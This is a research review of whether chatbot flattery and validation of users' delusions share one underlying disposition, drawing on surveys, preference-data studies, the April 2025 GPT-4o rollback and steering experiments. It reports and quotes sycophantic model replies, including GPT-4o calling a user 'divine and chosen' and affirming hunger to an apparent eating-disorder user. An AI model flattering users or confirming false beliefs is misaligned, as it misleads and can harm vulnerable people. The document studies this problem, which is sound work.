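# Whether flattery and delusion validation share one underlying disposition in chat models

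## What counts as flattery, as delusion validation and as a shared disposition

Chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tend to please their users. They praise weak essays and drop correct answers when a user objects. Researchers use "sycophancy" as an umbrella term for such excessive praise, agreement or validation. Some chat models have also gone along with users who were losing touch with reality, for instance by confirming that someone was watching them. The two behaviours came to wide notice together after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The company withdrew the update four days later as "overly flattering or agreeable". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes the same fault as sycophancy that took the form of endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

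Researchers disagree about whether flattery and delusion validation are signs of one disposition or separate behaviours that often occur together. Some defend a third view, that the problem lies in the feedback between user and model over a long conversation. The answer would help developers predict whether training a model to flatter less will also stop it from confirming delusions, or whether that takes separate work.

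### One message and five replies

Take an invented case. A user writes: "I've found a number pattern that breaks all encryption. I've been up three nights checking it. Am I crazy?" The claim is false as it stands, since at least one cipher, the one-time pad, leaves no pattern to find if people use it properly. A model might answer in any of these ways:

- "You have a remarkable mind, and very few people would have thought to look there. But the pattern doesn't break encryption."
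- "No. The pattern works, and it breaks all encryption."
- "Three nights without sleep, and wondering whether you're losing your mind. That sounds frightening."
- "Decide who should hear first, the banks or the government, and keep your notes offline until then."
- "I don't think the pattern does what you hope. You can check: ask a friend to encrypt a sentence, and see if you can read it. Sleep first, though, and if your thoughts keep racing, please talk to a doctor."

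The compliment about the remarkable mind is flattery, or sycophantic praise: exaggerated praise of the user or the user's ideas, whether or not the model accepts what the user claims. Here the model rejects the claim in its next breath. The flat "the pattern works" pays no compliment at all. It is sycophantic agreement, provided that the model would reject the same claim if someone asked about it neutrally. (A model that simply has its cryptography wrong is mistaken, which is a different fault.)

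The sympathetic reply is emotional validation. It acknowledges that the user's feelings are understandable, which does not require endorsing the belief behind them. Since October 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models have called for affirming the emotional experience but not the ungrounded belief. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage. In practice the distinction can be less clear, since "You're not crazy" on its own could comfort the person or confirm that the pattern is real, and only the rest of the reply would show which.

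The reply with advice about banks and governments assumes that the pattern works without stating it. This is premise acceptance, which means taking the user's account as given. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how models treat deluded and distressed users, calls this framing sycophancy. The last reply, which kindly corrects the user, does none of these things, though it is as warm as any of the others.

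A delusion is a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and one message cannot show that a belief is fixed. Someone who asks "Am I crazy?" still has doubts and might drop the idea after the friend's test. If the belief survives that test and several more, a model that treats it as true or adds to it validates a delusion. Benchmarks call this delusion confirmation, endorsement or reinforcement. The flat agreement clearly qualifies. The advice about the banks also qualifies on a broad reading, although *Lost in Delusion* scores premise acceptance separately from delusion confirmation. Flattery by itself does not qualify unless the delusion is about the user's own genius. In that case, "you have a remarkable mind" both praises the user and confirms the delusion, and no scoring scheme will separate the two cleanly.

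The media use "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis" to describe reports of people whose delusions began or worsened during heavy chatbot use. Neither term is a recognised diagnosis, and several psychiatrists object to this language because the reports mostly concern delusions, not other features of psychosis such as hallucinations or disordered thinking. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) instead use the term "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that form and grow through sustained interaction with a chatbot. They note that no reported case has established that the chatbot caused the delusion.

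### How researchers use the word sycophancy

The encryption replies are easy to tell apart on paper, but the research literature mostly uses one word for them, "sycophancy". Ye and colleagues gathered 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 that applied the word to model behaviour and gave a definition, a measurement or usable examples. They sorted the behaviours by what the model responds to and how. It can respond to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (traits or emotions). It can respond to each of these four explicitly or through framing, omission and tone, which makes eight cells. A paper can be in more than one cell. Two of the researchers independently assigned the papers to cells and agreed on 88.3% of the decisions.

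| What the model responds to | Papers on explicit forms | Papers on implicit forms | Where the encryption replies fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims one can check | 44 | 11 | Agreement (explicit), premise acceptance (implicit) |
| Opinions and interpretations | 30 | 16 | None |
| The user's traits | 12 | 1 | Praise (explicit) |
| The user's emotions | 11 | 5 | Sympathy (explicit), where unwarranted |

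The four replies other than the kind correction fall into four different cells. For every paper on open praise, there are more than three on open agreement with a checkable falsehood. Most of what researchers know about "sycophancy" is therefore about agreement, and applying any of it to flattery requires further evidence. The choice of cell can also reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in advice.

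Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 short descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% agreed that its main cause is training on human preferences, but they disagreed about what the word covers. The group's average ratings were very stable, with a reliability of 0.960 out of 1, but the reliability of any single expert's ratings was 0.184. This means the group produces a clear order from most to least sycophantic, while two experts picked at random may well disagree about a given item.

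Abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back ranks highest (2.13). Unwarranted praise scores 1.74, and affirming the user's feelings whether or not that is appropriate scores 1.40. Deferential language scores only 0.21, and a generally positive tone scores below zero. The experts counted behaviour towards a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open (1.13 on average) or implied (1.20). They counted behaviour towards the person as sycophantic when it was open (1.15) but hardly at all when it was implied (0.14). This last contrast is less secure because it lost statistical significance when Ye and colleagues recoded all negative ratings as neutral.

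None of the 24 descriptions mentions a delusion, so the survey doesn't show whether experts would count delusion validation as sycophancy. Even if they did, that would show how researchers use the word and settle little else.

### When the definition gives the answer

Several groups already class delusion validation as sycophancy. In *Bloom*, an open-source tool for testing models, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) define "delusional sycophancy" as a model worsening a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs by mirroring or validating them. They test flattery and deference to users as separate behaviours. When OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested each other's models in 2025, agreement with apparently delusional users was also classed as sycophancy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Augustin and colleagues observe that writers on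 AI-associated delusions apply the word "sycophancy" to validating beliefs, elaborating on them, being effusive and mirroring emotions.

Definitions like these class both flattery and delusion validation as sycophancy, but a shared label does not show that they come from one underlying disposition. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are both called jade but are different minerals.

The same slip can happen with a causal claim. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) calls sycophancy the root cause of delusional spiralling. The sycophantic chatbot in its mathematical model selects whatever evidence supports the user's present belief. It doesn't compliment the user, so the result concerns a form of agreement and doesn't cover flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta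 and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding scheme that is broad in a different way. It counts as sycophantic both ascribing grand significance to the user and giving a reflective summary, which restates what the user has just said, as good listeners often do. The kind correction above would be coded as sycophantic if it opened by repeating the user's theory.

Combining several behaviours into a single score causes similar trouble. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly, according to the criteria Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The classifier gave only one verdict per conversation, so the results don't show how much of the behaviour was flattery. Anthropic's page on protecting its users' well-being reports "sycophancy"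 and "encouragement of user delusion" as separate scores, so readers can at least ask whether the two rise and fall together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) goes further and divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage one-sided emotional attachment, separates this behaviour from sycophancy more cleanly, by describing a case of each without the other. A model can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, or push for an emotional bond without being sycophantic. The encryption replies separate flattery from delusion validation in the same way, since one combines praise with a rejection and another agrees without praise. These examples show that the two concepts are distinct, but whether the behaviours are separate in real models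 has to be tested by experiment.

### Preference training and model judges

In preference training, developers push a model towards the replies that people like. In the standard version, the model writes two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which reply a person would pick. The chat model then writes more replies, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the chat model towards replies that score high. This can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. If raters even slightly favour replies that share their opinions, the preference model learns to favour them too, and training passes this on to the chat model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* that people were more likely to prefer a reply that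 matched the user's views, and that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Developers now mix in other signals. Anthropic combines human feedback with data based on its own idea of Claude's character. In one exercise from 2026, it had Claude write two replies to invented requests for relationship advice while a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

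A model judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against a rubric. Most of the measurements in this field come from such judges, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of messages by hand. The scores depend heavily on the rubric. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for example, the judge rates flattery from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), with 5 as neutral, while a separate measure records how far the chatbot's considerations favour the user's initial leaning. Judges can agree well with human raters. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and the scores of their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own. Agreement was closest at the two ends of the scale. The few large disagreements came from borderline behaviour and from transcripts full of technical jargon, which a long conversation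 about a home-made theory of encryption is likely to contain. Another judge, GPT-5, gave noticeably different scores to the same transcript on different runs. If one judge scores both flattery and delusion validation in the same transcript, a gushing tone may raise both scores, and part of the correlation would then come from the judge rather than from a shared disposition in the chat model.

### Four meanings of "one disposition"

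Even with the terms fixed, people who say that flattery and delusion validation share a disposition may be making any of four claims.

1. The same training pressure causes both. Raters reward praise and also reward agreement, and the model learns to supply each.
2. One internal representation drives both. While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and researchers can add a chosen direction to these numbers to make a behaviour more or less frequent, which they call steering. On this claim a single direction would turn both behaviours up and down.
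3. Models high in one are high in the other. Testing this takes only scores for a good number of models.
4. Changing one changes the other. Make a model flatter less, leave everything else alone, and it will also confirm fewer delusions.

The claim about training can be true while the claim about change is false. A chat model could have learned praise from raters who enjoyed hearing that their poems were good, and agreement from raters who enjoyed hearing that they were right. Its developer could then reduce flattery by adding training examples with honest verdicts on bad poems. Those examples contain no false beliefs about the world, so the model may still tell the sleepless user that the pattern works.

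The other claims can also be true independently of one another. Flattery and delusion validation scores could rise and fall together across models only because careful companies work on both problems and careless ones on neither, even if the two behaviors have nothing in common inside the models. A common origin in training also does not guarantee a common representation. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) that steered praise and agreement independently.

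A shared disposition in the full sense is one underlying tendency that produces both behaviours, so that changing it changes both. The claims about representation and about change bear on this most directly. We would expect correlated scores and a common training history if such a tendency existed, but both can also occur without it. Experiments that change one behaviour and measure the other can also mislead if the intervention affects the model too broadly. A model that becomes curt with everyone or refuses to talk will flatter less and confirm fewer delusions, even if the two behaviours share no underlying tendency.

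## The view that both come from learning to please users

The simplest account of both behaviours is that developers trained chat models to please people and the models learned to do so too broadly. People tend to score a reply higher when it takes their side, and preference training makes high-scoring replies more frequent. A model that has learned to please will tell an ordinary user that a dull poem is wonderful. It will also agree with a user who believes the neighbours are spying on them. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* gives the popular version, in which "a single design flaw", training that treats the user as always right, damages both people's grip on reality and their moral judgement.

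Besides being simple, this account could explain how models learn to confirm delusions without many examples to learn from. Few of the people who compare replies for developers are likely to be deluded, so preference data can teach models little directly about how to respond to someone who is. If models trained on this data still tend to confirm delusions, the most obvious explanation is that they learned a general tendency to please from ordinary conversations.

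This view is right only if people reward agreement and that reward produces one tendency in the model rather than several. There is a good deal of evidence that people reward agreement, but much less that doing so produces a single tendency.

### How much people reward agreement

*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* is the usual starting point, although its models are now old (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). All five gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user claimed to like it. They dropped correct answers when a user doubted them. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when the question was neutral. The feedback effect is closest to flattery, and the poetry mistake is a form of premise acceptance.

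To test whether human preferences were behind this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and fit with the user's views. A statistical model then used these labels to predict which reply the person had chosen. Fit with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

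Claude 2's preference model had a similar weakness. It scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

By 2026 the evidence covered personal advice as well as facts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested eleven models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), four of them proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models answered 3,027 requests for advice and responded to 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as deceiving someone or forging a signature. They also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.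 In every case, the forum had voted that the poster was.

On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes. Of the replies that took a clear position on the harmful statements, 47% endorsed the act. The Decoder describes one case in which a user had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". That reply both praises the user and excuses the act, but the measure counts only the excuse.

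Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Endorsement left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also reported 6 to 9% more trust in the chatbot, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

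One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply between warm and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how highly they rated the reply, so they seem to have rewarded approval of their conduct rather than a friendly manner. But everyone received either approval or disapproval, so the ratings could reflect a liking for approval or a dislike of criticism. Adding a neutral reply for comparison would not easily settle which, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

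The reward for agreeableness may also level off. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions and with instructions for accuracy first, mild sycophancy or strong sycophancy. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the unmodified model, and also rated it lower for respect and trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the unmodified model. People seem to penalise a model for being less agreeable than usual without rewarding it for being more so. The instructions changed tone and agreement together, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which lowered the accuracy-first version's ratings.

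The newest check of the preference data, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found weaker pressure toward agreement than the simple account requires. It graded how far replies validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries.

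Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. On false moral and interpersonal claims, however, the gap in favor of agreement reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. The pressure to agree therefore depends heavily on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them to judge. A model could also learn from mostly valid claims that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with invalid ones too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point this out but didn't train a model on the data to test it.

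Developers train models with rewards from model judges as well as human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that favoured 20 such values, and separately on rubrics that favoured the opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind and 36.9% with the second. This 3-point difference is small, and the researchers had picked the values because they expected them to increase agreement. Rubrics for randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Other researchers have found that training for warmth can also increase sycophancy.

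### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update is the best-known case of this pressure affecting a product. OpenAI published two accounts of it within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains in more detail how this happened.

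OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

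OpenAI's checks before release gave little warning. The new version did well on the standard test sets, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. None of the tests that could hold up a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the new version. Within two days of the full release, it had changed its mind. It altered the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began to restore the old version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours.

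Users saw behavior that went well beyond compliments. OpenAI lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" alongside flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of absurd, unearned praise and quoted "You are divine and chosen". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

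The complaints suggest that flattery and the endorsement of delusional claims rose together, and Georgetown Law describes the fault in those terms, but nobody has published a measurement that would settle it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions delusions or gives a rate for flattery or anything else on the list, before or after the update. Users shared the most startling replies, and without running the same prompts on the previous version, we don't know how often it would have produced them too. "Divine and chosen" is also a poor test case because it is both a compliment and potentially a delusion of grandeur.

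Even a clean measurement would leave the cause uncertain, because the update changed several things at once and the rollback reversed them all together. Memory may have had a separate effect. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a one-paragraph user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The average rise was 7 points, with a range from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. No training took place between the two conditions, so some of what looks like a fixed habit depends on the context the model is given.

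### How selective agreement can make a false belief certain

Supporters of the joint account also need to explain how a habit of agreeing could take someone from a hunch to a delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* offers a mathematical model of this. The user in it is perfectly rational, in the sense of revising beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. There is one fact in question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts out thinking each answer equally likely. Every round of conversation then has the same four steps:

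1. The user voices an opinion. The more probable they think an answer is, the more often they voice it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π (pi), the sycophancy rate, it picks whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they have just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random, truthfully.
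4. The user updates their belief and the next round begins.

At π = 0 the chatbot is impartial, and at π = 1 it always panders. The chatbot has no aim to convince the user of anything. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

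An example shows why a rational user is at risk. Suppose the sleepless user with the number pattern starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the pattern breaks encryption. The chatbot passes on five reports that favour this belief, and the user takes each as twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. Each report doubles the odds, so after five they reach 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

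The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the chatbot would have passed on unfavourable reports just as readily. If it would have found or invented five favourable reports whatever the truth was, they carry no information and the odds should still be 1 to 1. The evidence in the simulations is weaker than in this example, because each report multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Five reports therefore give a probability of about 88%. A user who takes the reports at face value reaches 99% only after seeing twelve more for the false answer than against it.

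Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a factual chatbot, which can select what to report but can't make anything up. The other was a warned user, who knows that the chatbot may pander and tries to estimate how often it panders while weighing the evidence. This gives four variants with different thresholds.

| User | Chatbot | Values of π at which spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot | What else happens |
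|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | Can fabricate | 0.1 and above | Half of all conversations spiral at π = 1 |
| Unwarned | Factual only | 0.1 and above | Spirals are rarer than with fabrication |
| Warned | Can fabricate | 0.1 to 0.5 | The rate declines from 0.6, as the user catches on |
| Warned | Factual only | 0.2 and above | Spirals are rarer than for unwarned users |

A chatbot that reports only true evidence can still mislead, because with two pieces to choose from it can often find one that suits the user's belief. A single true report favours the false answer 40% of the time, but the chance that at least one of two does is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A user who voices the false belief to a factual chatbot that always panders will therefore hear support for it in nearly two rounds out of three. This selection is also harder to notice than fabrication, and once users are warned, the factual chatbot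 causes more spirals than the fabricating one.

United Nations University overstates the result when it describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" regardless of the user's initial scepticism. Even with a chatbot that always panders and freely invents evidence, half of the unwarned users end up sure of the truth, because they happened to voice the true opinion first. Users who start out more confident of the truth spiral less often.

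The size of π for real chatbots is also unclear. Chandra and colleagues take a rough figure of 50 to 70% from SycEval, the benchmark of factual rebuttals. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that models in the same benchmark switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. In any case, giving in to a rebuttal is different from choosing which evidence to mention.

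### From a shared pressure to a shared disposition

The Chandra model's simulations show that selective confirmation can be enough to produce false certainty. Because the simulated chatbot never praises anyone, the simulations don't show whether the habits of confirming and complimenting have the same source.

Batista and Griffiths separated flattery from validation in an experiment with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, and a chatbot gave them new examples in each round. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". One version of the chatbot chose examples that fitted the person's guess, like 8-10-12. Another praised the person's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to choose. A third was GPT-5.1 given only the task.

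Of the people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 11.8% of those who used the praising chatbot, 8.4% with the confirming one and 5.9% with the unmodified one. The unmodified chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one in how many people found the rule and how much their confidence rose. So an ordinary chatbot can cause the harm that Chandra and colleagues describe without being told to flatter anyone. The results don't rule out harm from praise, because the praising chatbot could also pick examples that fit the user's guess, and Batista and Griffiths report no direct test comparing it with the confirming one.

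They also list reasons other than preference training why a chatbot might confirm what a user says. It may be following instructions, having taken a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. Or it may continue the conversation in the way that best fits what the user has already said, as its original training to predict text would encourage. Either would produce confirmation but not compliments. GPT-4o's hunger affirmations could be an example of the first, because the user had asked for them.

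Even where preference training causes sycophancy, it does not necessarily push every kind in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. With more replies to choose from, the chosen ones agreed less with users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes about poets. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model, repetition of mistakes about poets increased, as did biased feedback. Some sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

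Naveed and Fain's results can be read as evidence of one tendency or two. Accuracy under repeated challenge fell from 81.9% with the accuracy-first instructions to 59.6% in the unmodified model, while the share of cases in which the model gave warmer feedback because the user "really liked" a piece of work rose from 65.2% to 94.7%. This suggests a single tendency. With the strongly sycophantic instructions, accuracy fell further, to 8.7%, but the feedback figure dropped slightly to 90.4% instead of rising, which suggests two separate tendencies. However, this second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feedback figure had little room to rise above 94.7%.

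The remaining argument is that models must apply to deluded users something they learned from ordinary ones. This is a good argument, but they may have learned only to agree. A model that learned to accept ordinary false claims might accept delusional ones for the same reason, while its habit of paying compliments stayed separate. The record of which replies people preferred would be the same whether the model learned one disposition or two.

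## The view that praise and agreement are separate behaviours

Activations can reveal differences that don't show up in preference data. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues compared a model's activations for praise and for agreement in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), and concluded that the two are separate behaviours. When they pushed a model towards one, the other barely changed. This is the most direct evidence against a single tendency to please, but the tests used sums and simple facts, so it bears on delusions only indirectly.

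### How to find a direction for praise

In the basic set-up, a user states an answer and the model replies. If the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also says 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If both say 6, the agreement is genuine. Some replies also contain a compliment such as "You are brilliant". Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology so that no compliment could be deserved.

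They built nine such datasets, covering arithmetic, cities and their countries, Spanish words, comparisons of size and general claims. They varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently, so that every combination occurred. Some replies contained phrases that only resemble praise, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the results would not depend on single words.

To exclude mistakes due to lack of knowledge, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. For each question, the model had to assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best one and give it in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

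A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces its own list of activations, h. For each behaviour and layer, the researchers calculated a difference-in-means direction, w:

w = (average h over replies with the behaviour) − (average h over replies without it)

Suppose that h had two numbers instead of thousands, and that four kinds of reply to a false claim gave these values:

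| | Corrects the claim | Agrees with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No praise | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Praise | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |

The replies with praise average (4, 2) and those without average (1, 2), so the direction for praise is (3, 0). The same subtraction for agreement gives (0, 2), which is at right angles to it. Adding (3, 0) to the plain correction at (1, 1) gives (4, 1), a correction with a compliment, like the "remarkable mind" reply to the sleepless user. Researchers call this steering. In general, they replace an activation h with h + αw, where w is the direction for a behaviour, α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour.

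### Steering one behaviour at a time

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, the cosine between praise and either sycophantic or genuine agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer. That alone is weak evidence, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But the same method can detect a shared direction, as it did for sycophantic and genuine agreement, which had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. That cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and then rose somewhat. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

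Directions at right angles could still interact when the model writes a reply, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models along each one. The table gives the change in the steered behaviour, then the change in the other behaviour that moved most, both in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
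| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The behaviours separate very clearly in the Qwen results, while praise separates less clearly in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Steering praise in that model changed it about five times as much as anything else, but the side effect of 7.9 points was larger than the effect of steering either kind of agreement directly. Perhaps the steering was too strong, since strong enough steering in almost any direction will disturb a model. Even so, the paper's claim that each behaviour can change "without affecting the others" is overstated for this case.

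The way praise was measured also limits the result. The model completed the words "you are" with a single adjective, and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering. So the experiment shows that one can change the adjective without changing the answer to the sum, but a single adjective is quite different from the flattery that users complained about in GPT-4o.

Another limitation is that steering had to create sycophantic agreement, whereas a developer wants to reduce it. On questions that passed the filter for what the model knows, the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim. The relevant test for reducing sycophantic agreement is a harder set of 2,451 questions. In one, the user suspects that there is a secret military base under Denver airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of cases. Steering against sycophantic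 agreement lowered this to 45.3%, a reduction of less than a tenth, and left agreement with true claims almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting the praise direction moved sycophantic agreement by only 0.2 points, so the behaviours stayed separate.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also used SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which a user keeps pressing a view or a false presupposition for several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in to the user about a quarter of a turn earlier and had no effect on praise.

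The researchers also removed one behaviour's directions from the activations and tested whether they could still detect the others. In the toy example, removing praise means setting the first number to zero, and the second number still shows whether the reply agrees. In the real models, the researchers could no longer detect a behaviour after removing its own directions, but they could still detect praise after removing agreement's directions, and agreement after removing praise's. Steering each behaviour also still worked after they removed the directions for the other two. These results add only limited evidence, because removing one direction would be expected to leave an almost perpendicular one largely intact.

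### Why a single sycophancy vector also works

Other researchers have successfully steered "sycophancy" as a single trait. The best-known example is *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes those vectors as directions extracted from descriptions of traits, and uses a similar method for characters such as a jester or an editor. A language model writes instructions for playing the character and questions to answer in that role. A model judge keeps the replies that show the character, and the researchers average the activations from those replies.

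If this method is applied to sycophancy, many of the replies will probably both flatter and agree. In the toy example, subtracting the plain correction at (1, 1) from the reply that both praises and agrees at (4, 3) gives (3, 2). Adding that vector increases praise and agreement together, even though they have separate directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this more generally, citing a result by Nora Belrose that a difference-in-means vector overlaps with the direction for each behaviour mixed into the labels. A coarse vector could therefore work whether there is one tendency or several.

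Lu and colleagues also credit *Persona Vectors* with showing that training can push a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. If training on data for one trait shifted another, the two traits might share a cause, or the training data might have contained both.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also treats sycophancy as one trait. It steers three small models with one mean-difference vector and uses a model judge to give each reply a single sycophancy score from 0 to 100. This score can't separate compliments from agreement.

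Some results also cast doubt on how cleanly steering can separate behaviours. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy also reduced agreement with true statements, even though the model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement. This result doesn't concern praise, but it conflicts with Vennemeyer's work, in which sycophantic and genuine agreement separated cleanly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no direction that reliably controlled whether the models gave in to pushback.

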